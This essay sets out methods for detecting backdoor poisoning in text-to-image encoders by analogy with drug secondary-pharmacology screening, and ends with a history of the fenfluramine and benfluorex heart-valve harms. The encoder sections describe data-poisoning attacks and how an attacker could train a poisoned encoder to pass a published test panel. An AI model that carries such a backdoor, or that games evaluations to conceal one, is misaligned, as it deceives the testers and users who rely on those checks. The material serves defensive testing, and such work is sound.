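A tester who compared only the clean and repaired models would find the same 25-point loss in the first three rows and couldn't tell what caused it. Comparing only the poisoned and repaired models would show no loss in the first row, even though users still get bad pictures. Song and colleagues made the second comparison because they were asking whether a repair preserves what the poisoned model could do, but it leaves out any damage from the attack itself.

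With all three models, the total loss splits into two parts. If $S$ is the success rate,

$$S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{repaired}}=\left(S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{poisoned}}\right)+\left(S_{\text{poisoned}}-S_{\text{repaired}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the attack's damage, and the second is the net change from the repair. A repair could fix 20 prompts and break 20 others without changing the success rate. Comparing each prompt's results across all three models, with the same random seeds, would reveal both groups.

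SDS can't be split this way. If an attack moves an embedding from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$ and a repair moves it back, each step has an SDS of 0.04, but the repaired encoder has an SDS of zero relative to the clean one. A large shift between the poisoned and repaired encoders can therefore be a sign of recovery.

### The experiment that would test the prediction

In a direct test, a researcher could poison several copies of the Stable Diffusion text encoder with the black-and-white attack, then repair each copy with ReFACT and, separately, with UCE. The clean, poisoned and repaired versions would receive the same prompts: Chen and Zhu's related and control prompts, requests for other styles such as sepia, and ordinary uses of the trigger. The researcher would measure ASR with the trigger and count how many requests for black and white without the trigger produce colour pictures.

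If Chen and Zhu are right, ASR will fall to nearly zero while the rate of unwanted colour pictures stays where the attack left it. If that rate returned to the clean encoder's level, they would be wrong about that repair. If it rose further, the repair would have added damage. The editing is quick. Wang and colleagues report about 63 seconds per sample for ReFACT and 5 for UCE.

The experiment should also include a clean encoder that has gone through the same repair, which would show whether the repair does harm when there is no backdoor to remove. This matters because a developer who repairs every suspicious download will sometimes repair a clean encoder. Abad and colleagues recommend this check for every defence and found that most papers don't discuss what happens without a backdoor.

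If the damage survives trigger removal, Chen and Zhu suggest training the encoder to match a clean reference on a wide range of prompts. But a developer who has a trusted clean version of the same encoder could install that instead. Matching would be useful mainly when the suspect encoder has learned something the reference lacks, such as the vocabulary of medical images. The training would have to remove the attacker's changes without removing the useful ones.

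## Laboratory screening for unintended effects

A developer with a suspect encoder usually doesn't know which meanings an attack or a repair may have damaged. Drug developers have a similar problem. They design a compound to act on one protein, but the average small-molecule drug, a class that includes most tablets, interacts with about 6 to 12, according to *The Missing Enzymes*. Laboratories therefore test a new drug against a panel of other proteins, many of them linked to past side effects, before anyone takes it. Pharmacologists call this secondary pharmacology to distinguish it from the study of the intended target, as Bassan and colleagues explain. An encoder could be tested in much the same way, with groups of related prompts in place of proteins.

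### How a drug panel works

Most proteins on a panel are receptors (which receive chemical signals), ion channels (which let charged particles through cell membranes), enzymes (which speed up reactions) or transporters (which carry substances across membranes). To test a receptor, the laboratory mixes it with a labelled molecule that binds to it, adds the compound and measures how much of the labelled molecule the compound displaces. To test an enzyme, the laboratory measures how much the compound slows the enzyme's reaction.

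Screening usually starts at a concentration of 10 micromolar (µM). *Mutacin 1140 Lantibiotic Variants Are Efficacious Against Clostridium difficile Infection* (Kers, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) describes how a commercial laboratory screened the study's candidate antibiotics in 44 tests. The laboratory ran each test twice, alongside a reference compound for which it had past results. Inhibition above 50% counted as a significant effect that called for further tests. Results between 25% and 50% counted as weak to moderate, and anything lower was probably noise.

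The next step is a dose-response test, which repeats the measurement at several concentrations to find the AC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. In the simplest case, a compound at concentration $C$ produces a fraction of the maximum effect equal to

$$\frac{C}{C+\mathrm{AC50}}.$$

A 50% effect at 10 µM therefore implies an AC50 of 10 µM, and a 91% effect at the same concentration implies an AC50 of about 1 µM.

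Developers then compare the AC50 with the amount of drug in a patient's blood:

$$\text{safety margin}=\frac{\mathrm{AC50}}{\text{highest free concentration in plasma}}.$$

Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues (2023), in *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations*, used tests of marketed drugs to calculate margins, dividing each AC50 by the drug's peak free concentration (the amount not bound to proteins in the blood). They treated a margin of 10 or less as potentially relevant in the body. The cancer drug sunitinib had an AC50 below 10 µM in 51% of its tests, but its free concentration peaks at only 0.0063 µM, so an AC50 of 1 µM gives a margin of about 160. Only its intended activity had a margin of 10 or less.

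The antibiotic cefepime showed the opposite pattern. None of its AC50 values was below 10 µM, but its free concentration reaches 260 µM, so six weak activities may matter. If one of them had an AC50 of 500 µM, its margin would be 1.9, but a test at 10 µM would show an effect of only 2%. A fixed dose can therefore miss relevant effects as well as flag irrelevant ones. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* describes how researchers partly addressed this by repeating the screen at 100 µM for six chemicals that were toxic to cells only above that concentration.

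### From 44 targets to thousands

AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer compared their screening methods in *Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes, Brown and colleagues, 2012), which proposed a panel of 44 targets. The panel had 24 receptors on cell membranes, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two receptors in the cell nucleus and one kinase (a type of enzyme that pharmacologists often count separately). *Challenging the status quo* (Berridge, Pierson and colleagues, 2024) counts 30 of the 44 as relevant to the heart and blood vessels.

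Regulators in the United States and Europe require only one such test for every new drug. This test measures effects on the hERG potassium channel, because blocking the channel can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Drugs that act on the brain also need tests at targets linked to abuse. Companies choose the other targets in their screening panels, and *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024), a survey of 18 companies, found that these panels may vary substantially. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, by FDA scientists, puts the typical number of targets at 80 to 100, while *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of about 70 to 200.

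Larger panels can still have the same gaps. In *The Missing Enzymes*, Maciag and Karamyan reviewed 3,849 articles and found 85 that reported screens of at least 30 targets. Enzymes other than kinases made up only 11% of the targets, and 19 of the 85 studies tested none. Yet these enzymes account for 31% of the proteins through which approved small-molecule drugs work. Companies may have run more tests that they didn't publish.

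Habit probably explains much of the choice of enzymes in these screens. The six enzymes that appeared most often were the six on the 2012 panel. Eurofins, a contractor that sells a ready-made panel identical to the 2012 list, ran nearly 70% of the screens. Only about a third of the studies that tested any enzymes included angiotensin-converting enzyme, although blocking it can cause angioedema, a dangerous swelling. Panels can change, since the number of kinases on recommended lists has risen from one or none to 20.

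Liu and colleagues, at Johnson & Johnson, chose target proteins based on their effects in people. People born with an altered gene can show what happens when the corresponding protein works differently. The team combined seven genetics databases with two on drugs and scored each protein by how many records and separate databases linked it to a symptom or disease. The resulting list has 11,713 proteins affecting 22 organ systems, 9,308 of them supported only by genetic evidence. The team also produced a core panel of 500 proteins and 3,453 lists for investigating particular symptoms.

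The full list covers more than half of the roughly 20,000 proteins that human genes encode, so being on it is little indication of how dangerous a protein is. The method accepts false alarms in order to catch every plausible risk, and it ignores how much of a drug reaches each organ. Liu and colleagues also considered making a list of harmless proteins, but decided against it because a protein with no recorded effects may be poorly studied.

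### A hit is a hazard

A hit on a panel shows that a compound can affect a protein, which is a hazard, but not that the compound will harm a patient. In Sutherland and colleagues' data, the median safety margin was 2.4 for intended activities, 80 for unintended activities already in the literature, and 353 for unpublished ones. Most unintended activities therefore probably have no effect at ordinary doses.

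The links between proteins and side effects are also uncertain. Sutherland and colleagues checked 719 links from the literature against recorded side effects, and 64% were not statistically significant. Some of these links may still be real, because few of the drugs studied acted on certain proteins. Berridge and colleagues note that a result that suggests a heart risk often goes unverified until an animal study.

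A drug that produces no hits on a screening panel may still affect proteins that the panel doesn't include. Even a panel that included every protein would miss some harm. *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins associated with therapeutic modalities* attributes only about 75% of adverse drug reactions to a drug's pharmacological activity.

### An equivalent panel for encoders

| Drug panel | Encoder panel |
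|---|---|
| A protein | A semantic neighbourhood, such as watercolour painting |
| A reference compound | A reference encoder and control prompts |
| Inhibition above 50% | More drift than honest retraining causes |
| Dose-response test | Fresh prompts at increasing distances from the neighbourhood |
| Safety margin | Extra failures, given how often users make such requests |

The last two rows are loose matches because an encoder has no dose. Instead, the variables are how close a prompt is to the damaged meaning and how many people use it.

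The neighbourhoods should include styles, objects, people, places and medical terms. Chen and Zhu tested two styles and one object in their main experiments, so a panel copied from published attacks could include too few meanings from the other groups, just as drug panels include too few enzymes. Request logs would show which meanings people use most, but medical terms should be included even if they are rare, because an error there could do more harm. The panel also shouldn't be limited to a short list of fragile meanings, because Song and colleagues found that different repairs damaged different classes.

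Few past hits are a poor reason to drop a neighbourhood, because a hit rate measures how often a problem occurs, not how serious it is. *Off-targetP ML* (Naga, Muster and colleagues, 2022) describes Roche's 50-target drug panel, on which 36% of the compounds tested hit the muscarinic M1 receptor, while only 2 of 1,145 hit a glycine receptor.

A tester who has a limited number of prompts and doesn't know the attacker's target should try a few prompts near each of many concepts. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of 1,000 concepts, an attack damages 10% of the prompts near the target, and the tester can run 6,000 prompts.

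| Design | Chance of including the target | Chance of then including a damaged prompt | Overall chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 neighbourhoods, 120 prompts each | 5% | Over 99% | 5% |
| 200 neighbourhoods, 30 prompts each | 20% | 96% | 19% |

Testing all 1,000 concepts with 30 prompts each would take 30,000 prompts. This is practical if the tester has a reference encoder, because calculating SDS requires only embeddings, and a single graphics processor can produce that many in minutes. Without a reference encoder, the tester would have to generate and judge 30,000 pictures, and would probably use a smaller panel instead.

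### Choosing a cut-off

Drug laboratories base the 50% rule on long experience, which encoder testers lack. Each neighbourhood probably needs its own drift limit, since retraining without poisoned data may move some neighbourhoods more than others.

One solution is to retrain 20 clean encoders and run the panel on each. For every neighbourhood, the tester subtracts the mean SDS of the control prompts from that of the test prompts and uses the highest of the 20 results as the cut-off. If a suspect encoder is actually clean and of the same kind, it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the cut-off in a given neighbourhood. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, that produces about 48 false alarms, so a result above the cut-off should lead to another test rather than a verdict.

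The 20 encoders also need training similar to the suspect's. An encoder legitimately adapted for hospital use would drift on medical terms, and this drift would look suspicious if the other encoders had been retrained on everyday captions.

### A small panel, from prompt to follow-up

Suppose a company wants to check an image generator's encoder against a reference encoder. It tests six neighbourhoods with 30 prompts each, covering five subjects in six wordings. The prompts for black-and-white photography include "a grayscale photo of a bus" and "a monochrome photo of a bus", and one of the 30 controls is "a photo of a bus". The control for "a canal in Venice" is "a canal in a city". The results below are invented.

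| Neighbourhood | Mean SDS, test prompts | Mean SDS, controls | Difference | Cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black-and-white photography | 0.060 | 0.010 | **0.050** | 0.020 |
| Watercolour painting | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Bicycles | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Older people | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Venice | 0.030 | 0.010 | **0.020** | 0.015 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

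Black-and-white photography and Venice exceed their cut-offs. The company should also look at each wording separately. If "grayscale" prompts drifted by 0.12 more than their controls and the other five wordings didn't differ from theirs, the average difference across the neighbourhood would be only 0.020, which does not exceed the cut-off.

The company next writes 200 prompts for each of the two neighbourhoods, with new subjects and wordings. It generates pictures with both encoders from the same random seeds. A short program checks the black-and-white pictures for colour, and people who don't know which encoder produced which picture judge the Venice pictures.

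| Neighbourhood | Failures with reference encoder | Failures with suspect encoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black-and-white photography | 6 of 200 (3%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| Venice | 8 of 200 (4%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |

The Venice result resembles sunitinib's, with activity in the screen and no sign of harm, but the black-and-white result is a measured loss of function. For a service with 2,000 black-and-white requests a day, a 23-percentage-point rise in the failure rate would mean about 460 more failures daily. Testing prompts for sepia and film noir would then show how far the damage extends.

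None of this proves that somebody attacked the encoder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural Trojans", exploitable weaknesses that models pick up from ordinary training data. Careless retraining could also damage the encoder's handling of black-and-white prompts. But the company can reject the encoder without knowing the cause.

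Passing the panel doesn't prove that an encoder has no backdoor. Chen and Zhu's single-token attack did almost no damage to ordinary prompts, so an encoder with that backdoor could pass every item.

### Training to pass the panel

The main objection to a published panel is that an attacker can train the encoder to pass it. The Rickrolling attack already trains the poisoned encoder to keep its normal output on ordinary captions, and an attacker can add the panel's prompts to those captions. The encoder would then pass the panel while still encoding other prompts wrongly.

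Drug panels have a milder version of this problem, because chemists choose among molecules partly by their panel results. *The Missing Enzymes* notes that recent small-molecule drugs have significantly fewer off-target interactions than those approved over a decade ago. The panels are meant to reduce these interactions, but choosing molecules that do well on the usual targets gives no protection against interactions with targets that nobody tests.

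Models can do much better on public tests than on new ones even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a model that detects harmful prompts scored 91% on public test prompts and 34% on newly written ones. This gap suggests that the model had overfitted to the public tests or seen them in training.

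If an attacker trained the encoder to pass a broad panel, some users would at least benefit. Protecting 30 prompts about monochrome photography preserves those requests and probably some similar ones. The more of a neighbourhood the panel covers, the less damage remains for the attacker to hide. But a tester might mistake good results on the protected prompts for evidence about all the others.

The obvious way to guard against overfitting to a test is to keep its prompts hidden. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test for chatbots with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones. The organisers published only a tenth of the practice set, and they use reserve prompts to check for overfitting. Reese and colleagues' programme likewise ran backdoor detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen.

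Test prompts are easier to keep secret with a downloaded encoder than with a chatbot, because the tester can run the encoder on a private computer and the prompts never reach the attacker. If a company offers its encoder only through an online service, every test sends the prompts to that company.

But outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts are sensible or have fair controls, so they have to trust whoever wrote them. Honest developers also learn less from a failure. If the tester reveals that the encoder failed on "grayscale photo of a bus", the developer can investigate, but that prompt is no longer secret. Even scores for each neighbourhood help an attacker who can submit many versions of an encoder and see which changes improve the scores. Limiting submissions and reporting only pass or fail would give attackers less information, but would also tell honest developers almost nothing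 about what to fix.

Replacing prompts regularly limits the damage from leaks but adds work. If testers replaced a quarter of a 30,000-prompt panel each year, they would need 7,500 new prompts, plus controls, and would have to run them through the 20 honest encoders to set new cut-offs. They would also need to rerun older suspect encoders on the new prompts, because otherwise a change in scores could come from the prompts alone. They could do this because a stored copy of an encoder doesn't change.

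An easier compromise is to publish the rules for making prompts and draw the actual prompts at random for each test. With 50 subjects and 20 wordings, a neighbourhood has 1,000 possible prompts. An attacker could still protect all 1,000, so some neighbourhoods should stay secret as well.

Testers could also write one large set of prompts for each neighbourhood and publish a randomly chosen half. The two halves should give similar results on an encoder whose maker hasn't trained on the public half. If mean SDS were 0.01 on the public prompts and 0.05 on the hidden ones, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance in a large set, and the tester would have good reason to suspect that someone had trained the encoder to pass.

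## Observation after approval: heart-valve damage from fenfluramine and benfluorex

Fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant, left the market in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves. Benfluorex, which the body converts into the same active substance, stayed on sale in France until 2009. Researchers used case reports, a case-control study, cohorts and a randomised trial to answer different questions about the damage. The trial lasted a year and enrolled 846 patients, so an earlier trial of ordinary size could probably have found the harm if it had included heart scans.

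### How one metabolite damages heart valves

Servier, a French drug company, began selling fenfluramine in 1963. The liver turns more than three quarters of the drug into a metabolite called norfenfluramine (Samanta, 2022, *Fenfluramine*). Norfenfluramine suppresses appetite, but it also activates the 5-HT2B receptor, a protein on heart-valve cells that normally responds to serotonin.

*Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* (Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues, 2012) describes how activating the receptor damages the valve. Certain cells multiply and produce more of the material that surrounds them. Thick white plaques form on the valve, and its flaps no longer close completely. Blood leaks backwards, which doctors call regurgitation. A small leak is common in healthy people and causes no symptoms, while a large one can require surgery.

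Samanta thinks that fenfluramine prevents epileptic seizures mainly through two serotonin receptors other than 5-HT2B. In that use, the valve damage is off-target in the strict sense. A receptor panel can test for activity at 5-HT2B, but researchers identified the receptor's likely role in the damage only in 2000, three years after fenfluramine's withdrawal.

### The 24 women

In July 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported valve disease in 24 women who had taken fenfluramine with phentermine, another appetite suppressant. The FDA had approved each drug alone for a few weeks' use, but doctors were widely prescribing them together for much longer. The women had taken the combination for about a year on average, and five needed new valves. All 24 had damage on the left side of the heart, according to the CDC report *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine*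 (1997).

A case series like this has no comparison group. Suppose a million people take a drug, and 1 in 10,000 people develops serious valve disease each year anyway. About 100 users a year would become ill even if the drug had no effect, and a clinic could easily collect 24 of them. The FDA (1997) acknowledged that it had no conclusive evidence of a causal link but warned doctors because this kind of valve disease was rare in otherwise healthy obese women of that age.

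The damage also looked unusual. In its advisory on 33 women, with a mean age of 43, the FDA noted that their valves resembled those of patients with carcinoid syndrome, in which tumours release serotonin. The agency wrote to more than 700,000 doctors and institutions, and over 100 further cases soon reached the authorities. The manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, a more potent form, from the US market that September.

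Scanning former users was an obvious next step, but the results needed a baseline for comparison. *Valve Disease and Diet Pills* cites a study of 4,352 healthy adults aged 23 to 35, in which 10.9% had a leaking mitral valve and 1.2% a leaking aortic valve, both on the left side of the heart. It also points out that doctors had very little information on how common such leaks were in obese people.

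Dahl, Allen and colleagues (2008), in *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, scanned 5,743 former users in Utah. They found at least a mild aortic leak or a moderate mitral leak in 19.6% of the women and 11.8% of the men. They had no group of non-users, so they compared people who had taken the drug for different lengths of time. Each additional three months of use raised the odds of an aortic leak by about 32%, after allowing for age and sex. This trend is much better evidence than the raw percentages, although doctors had referred only about half of the county's former users and may have chosen those who worried them most.

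Thirty-eight of the patients had valve surgery, and 25 of them had clear signs of damage from the drug. Among the 1,020 people with more than one scan, aortic leaks improved in about 22% and worsened in about 15%. Stopping the drug may have allowed some valves to recover, but repeated measurements also vary, and an unusually bad first result tends to be followed by a better one.

### Why benfluorex stayed on sale for 33 years

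Servier launched benfluorex in France in 1976 under the name Mediator. Doctors were supposed to prescribe it alongside a diet to people with high blood fats or to overweight people with diabetes. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011) compared the recommended doses of benfluorex and fenfluramine in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR*, the report of an official French inquiry. A daily dose of 450 mg of benfluorex or 60 mg of fenfluramine produced about the same concentration of norfenfluramine in the blood, roughly 50 nanograms per millilitre, so both drugs exposed the heart valves to similar levels of it.

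The World Health Organization had given benfluorex a name ending in "-orex", its suffix for appetite suppressants. Servier tried to have the name changed, arguing that the effect on appetite was very weak, and promoted the drug for its effects on fat and sugar instead. In 1995, a study linked appetite suppressants to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and often fatal disease of the arteries in the lungs. The French medicines agency restricted "all" appetite suppressants, but applied this only to products approved for that purpose, which left out benfluorex. In the same year, the health ministry banned pharmacists from using benfluorex in medicines they mixed themselves, because it was an appetite suppressant.

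Two years later, France suspended fenfluramine's approval because of its harms. The Lancet (2011) records that in April 1997 the agency also revoked approval of benfluorex for diabetes, then reversed the decision two months later. Bensadon and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

In February 1999, a Marseille cardiologist reported a damaged aortic valve in a patient taking benfluorex. A case of pulmonary arterial hypertension followed in June. The agency's drug-safety unit saw the connection with fenfluramine and asked for a faster review, but then downgraded the valve case to "doubtful" without requesting the full medical file. A technical committee met 17 times between 1995 and 2005, but the question of withdrawing the drug did not reach the national committee's agenda in that period.

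Bensadon and colleagues conclude that France should have withdrawn benfluorex in 1999. That decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, since two reports can't show how often a drug causes harm. But the argument also relies on the metabolite benfluorex shares with fenfluramine, the known damage from fenfluramine, and the weak evidence that benfluorex helped people with diabetes. Together these justified at least a study that scanned patients' valves. In 2001, Servier sent the agency a plan for a one-year trial with scans, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone had carried it out.

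After a Spanish report of valve disease in 2003, Servier took benfluorex off the market in Spain and Italy. France's national audit court criticised the French drug agency in 2006 for saying nothing about the Spanish withdrawal, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'étrange confusion de l'ancien directeur de l'Afssaps*. The agency's director wrongly replied that benfluorex had left the French market too. In 2007 the agency withdrew approval for high blood fats but kept it for diabetes. It didn't notify doctors, and the share of prescriptions outside the approved uses rose from about 20% to about 70%.

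Bensadon and colleagues mainly blame Servier, which they say misrepresented the drug and lobbied for it for 35 years. They also criticise an agency that kept asking for more studies while patients were still taking the drug. Requests for more efficacy trials did little to establish whether the drug damaged heart valves, though each may have seemed reasonable at the time.

Doctors rarely reported the damage because most didn't suspect the drug. Prescrire International's *Drug-induced heart valve disease* (2020) counts more than 2,800 cases of valve disease that doctors diagnosed before 2010 and later linked to benfluorex. By 2010, only 30 reports had named the drug, equal to about 1% of those cases. Some of the later links may be mistaken, since publicity encourages people to reinterpret old illnesses, but that can't account for most of the gap. Many cardiologists had blamed rheumatic fever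 because their textbooks described similar damage as rheumatic, although the disease had almost disappeared in France. In 1,861 of the cases reported by 2015, patients kept taking benfluorex after their diagnosis.

### Case-control studies and cohorts

Researchers can look for a drug's harm from several starting points, and the starting point largely determines what they can learn.

| Design | Where researchers start | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
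|---|---|---|---|
| Case report or series | Patients who became ill while taking the drug | That a possible harm deserves study | Whether they would have become ill anyway |
| Case-control study | People with and without a disease | Whether past use is more common among the ill | How many users become ill |
| Cohort | Users and non-users | How often each group becomes ill | Whether the groups differed in other ways |
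| Randomised trial | Patients assigned to treatments by chance | Whether the treatment caused a difference | Harms too rare, slow or hidden for the trial to record |

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and her colleagues had seen six patients with lung or valve disease who had taken benfluorex. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* describes the case-control study they then ran at their hospital. They reasoned that if an unsuspected drug was damaging valves, the people it harmed should be among the patients whose valve disease had no known cause. They found 27 such cases among 682 patients with mitral regurgitation. For each case, they chose two controls of the same sex and similar age whose disease did have a known cause.

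Nurses who didn't know which patients were cases asked them and their doctors about past medicines. Nineteen of the 27 cases had used benfluorex, against 3 of the 54 controls. The odds of past use were 19 to 8 among the cases and 3 to 51 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of

$$\frac{19/8}{3/51}\approx40.4.$$

The cases were also heavier, more likely to have diabetes and more likely to have used dexfenfluramine, which could have damaged their valves. Adjusting for these differences reduced the odds ratio to 17.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 83.0. The study was too small to measure the effect precisely, but even an odds ratio of 3.5 is a strong association.

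Choosing controls whose valve disease had a known cause could have hidden part of the effect. If doctors in Brest had mistaken drug damage for rheumatic disease, some people harmed by the drug would have been among the controls. This probably didn't happen often, because all three controls who used benfluorex started it after their valve diagnosis. But the study can't show the average user's risk, because the nineteen exposed cases could have come from 1,000 users or 100,000, and the hospital's records of sick people don't include the total number of users.

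The French national health insurer could count users from its payment records. In *Benfluorex, valvulopathies cardiaques et décès*, Weill, Païta and colleagues (2010) followed 303,259 people who received benfluorex in 2006. By the end of 2009, hospitals had admitted 556 of them for leaking valves, about 1 in 545. By July 2010, 58 of these patients had died. Some of the deaths had other causes, including leukaemia and brain cancer, and there was no comparison group, so 58 is not the number of deaths caused by the drug.

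An earlier study by the insurer's researchers did have a comparison group. It covered about a million people with diabetes, roughly 4% of whom took benfluorex. Derumeaux and colleagues report that users were 2.9 times as likely as non-users to be hospitalized for a leaking valve (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.7). The risk was greater in people who had taken more of the drug.

Payment records don't include patients' weight, and people who took an appetite suppressant were probably heavier. Suppose obesity doubles the risk, and 80% of users but 40% of non-users were obese. Obesity alone would then make users $1.8/1.4\approx1.29$ times as likely to go into hospital. Dividing 2.9 by 1.29 leaves a ratio of about 2.2. Obesity would need a much larger effect, or a much more uneven distribution, to explain the whole result.

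The ratio also gives a rough estimate of the national harm. If users have 2.9 times the usual risk, the drug accounts for $1.9/2.9$, or about 66%, of their cases. That is about 360 of the 556 people in the later follow-up, over four years. Le Quotidien du Médecin describes how Agnès Fournier and Mahmoud Zureik extended this kind of calculation to everyone who had used benfluorex since the 1970s. They estimated about 3,100 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths, according to HealthDay's *Fen-Phen Derivative Likely Caused >1,000 Deaths in France*.

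These totals depend on the assumption that users in 2006 had similar risks to users decades earlier. The inquiry's second report, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), gave a range of 500 to 2,000 deaths based on the studies then available. The exact total is uncertain, but even the lowest figure is many deaths for a drug with so little benefit.

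### A one-year trial that scanned the valves

In the REGULATE trial, reported by Derumeaux and colleagues, Servier originally wanted to know whether benfluorex controlled blood sugar about as well as pioglitazone, another diabetes drug. Doctors in eight countries randomly assigned 423 patients to each treatment for a year. Because of case reports from other doctors, the researchers added ultrasound scans of the heart at the beginning and end.

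Two experts compared each patient's scans side by side without knowing which drug the patient had taken. They had usable pairs for 615 of the 846 patients.

| New or worse regurgitation | Benfluorex | Pioglitazone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any valve | 82 patients (27%) | 33 patients (11%) |
| Aortic valve | 42 patients (14%) | 3 patients (1%) |
| Mitral valve | 22 patients (7%) | 14 patients (5%) |
| Tricuspid valve | 33 patients (11%) | 17 patients (6%) |

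The odds ratio for a new or worse leak in any valve was 2.97 (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 4.63). This is larger than the risk ratio of about 2.5 because leaks were common. Benfluorex caused a new or worse leak in about one extra patient for every six treated.

The trial needed a comparison group because 84% of patients already had at least one valve that worked imperfectly at the start. A single scan at the end would have shown leaks in most people on either drug. Pioglitazone might in theory have protected valves and so exaggerated the difference, but Derumeaux and colleagues considered that unlikely. Servier managed and analysed the data, but bias in its favour can't explain a result that went against its own product.

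Nearly all the new leaks were minor, and none caused symptoms. Only two patients on benfluorex and three on pioglitazone developed a leak one grade above minor. REGULATE therefore showed that benfluorex damages valves, but not how often the damage becomes dangerous. The evidence of serious illness came from the Brest patients and the insurance records.

The trial's other safety measures did not reveal the problem. Serious adverse events affected 32 patients on benfluorex and 37 on pioglitazone. Seven patients in each group stopped treatment because of heart problems. Without the scans, a reader would reasonably have concluded that benfluorex was no more harmful to the heart than pioglitazone.

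A trial did not have to be large to detect the valve damage if it used heart scans. With leaks in 27% of one group and 11% of the other, about 90 usable pairs of scans per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospital admissions for leaking valves are too rare to use instead of scans. At the rate in the insurer's 2006 follow-up, 423 patients treated for a year would have about 0.2 such admissions. If the rate without benfluorex were about a third as high, a one-year trial would need more than 50,000 people per group to detect the difference.

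Servier had sponsored large trials of benfluorex before REGULATE. The official inquiry discusses them as evidence about blood sugar and does not mention valve scans. One lasted only 18 weeks, which may have been too short for the damage to develop. But fenfluramine's history had given researchers a reason to scan valves since 1997. The 2001 plan included both scans and a full year of treatment, so an ordinary trial could have detected the harm years before anyone measured it.

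France suspended benfluorex in November 2009 after the agency received early results from REGULATE and Brest. Even then, Servier proposed keeping it on sale, with regular heart scans and prescriptions limited to specialists.

### Fenfluramine returns for severe epilepsy

Regulators later accepted a similar arrangement for fenfluramine because its benefit was much larger. Belgian doctors had noticed that it reduced seizures in children and obtained government permission to keep using it after 1997. In 2020, the United States and the European Union approved it for Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in childhood. The FDA added Lennox–Gastaut syndrome, another severe epilepsy, in 2022.

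In one trial of 119 patients with Dravet syndrome, the higher dose of fenfluramine reduced monthly convulsive seizures by 62% relative to placebo. Other medicines had not stopped these patients' seizures, and frequent seizures put them at risk of sudden death. A risk of valve damage that is unacceptable for weight loss may be worth taking for these patients.

The maximum daily dose in the main trials was 26 mg, while the women in the 1997 series had typically taken 40 to 60 mg. The difference is smaller relative to body weight, because many of the new patients are children. A 30 kg child on 0.7 mg per kilogram takes 21 mg a day, whereas an 80 kg adult on 50 mg takes about 0.6 mg per kilogram. But children seem to clear the drug faster, so a similar dose for their weight need not produce a higher concentration in the blood.

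The longest follow-up is reassuring but very small. Samanta describes ten Belgian patients who had taken fenfluramine for 9 to 30 years. Three had slightly thickened valves that stayed stable for more than five years, and none had a valve that worked badly. By the exact form of the rule of three, zero cases among ten patients is still consistent with a true rate of up to 26%.

In the United States, fenfluramine carries a boxed warning about valve disease and pulmonary arterial hypertension. Patients have a heart scan before treatment, every six months during it, and again three to six months after stopping. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* (Zhong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed reports to the FDA covering 2,612 patients from mid-2020 to the end of 2024. Leaks in each of the four heart valves were reported more often than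 expected from reports about other drugs, as was pulmonary arterial hypertension.

These results are a reason to continue the scans, but they don't show how often the drug damages valves at its new doses. Doctors scan fenfluramine patients twice a year and most other patients never, so they will find more harmless leaks in the fenfluramine group. The same problem affects two possible harms that the label didn't list, fluid around the heart and a widened aorta, since a scan can reveal both. Comparing fenfluramine patients with patients who have the same epilepsies and the same scans, but take other medicines, would separate the drug's effects from the effects of frequent scanning.

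### Checking an encoder's relatives

French regulators grouped drugs by their approved purpose and so missed the metabolite that benfluorex shared with fenfluramine. Someone investigating a poisoned encoder could make a similar mistake. Suppose a company finds that an encoder it downloaded for an image generator fails on requests for black-and-white photographs. Another company may have fine-tuned a copy of that encoder on medical images and released it under a new name. A search for other image-generation encoders would miss that copy, which could contain the same damage.

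The search should instead follow what the encoders have in common, such as their starting weights, training data or training code. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can identify exact copies, but it changes if even one weight changes. To find altered copies, developers need a record of which encoder each new one came from. Without that record, comparing the weights may help, because a lightly retrained copy will usually be much closer to its parent than to an encoder trained from scratch.

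Drugs can also share a mechanism without being chemically similar. Pergolide and cabergoline, which treat Parkinson's disease, activate the 5-HT2B receptor and can damage valves too. The equivalent for encoders would be two unrelated models that attackers poisoned with the same method and similar targets. If one fails on monochrome photographs, it is worth testing the other on them too.

The known failure should also determine what the tester measures. For the medical encoder, that means attaching it to a compatible image generator, requesting black-and-white pictures and counting how many contain colour, even if its users have never complained. At the failure rates from the earlier panel example (3% for the clean encoder and 26% for the damaged one), about 40 prompts per encoder would probably be enough to detect the difference.

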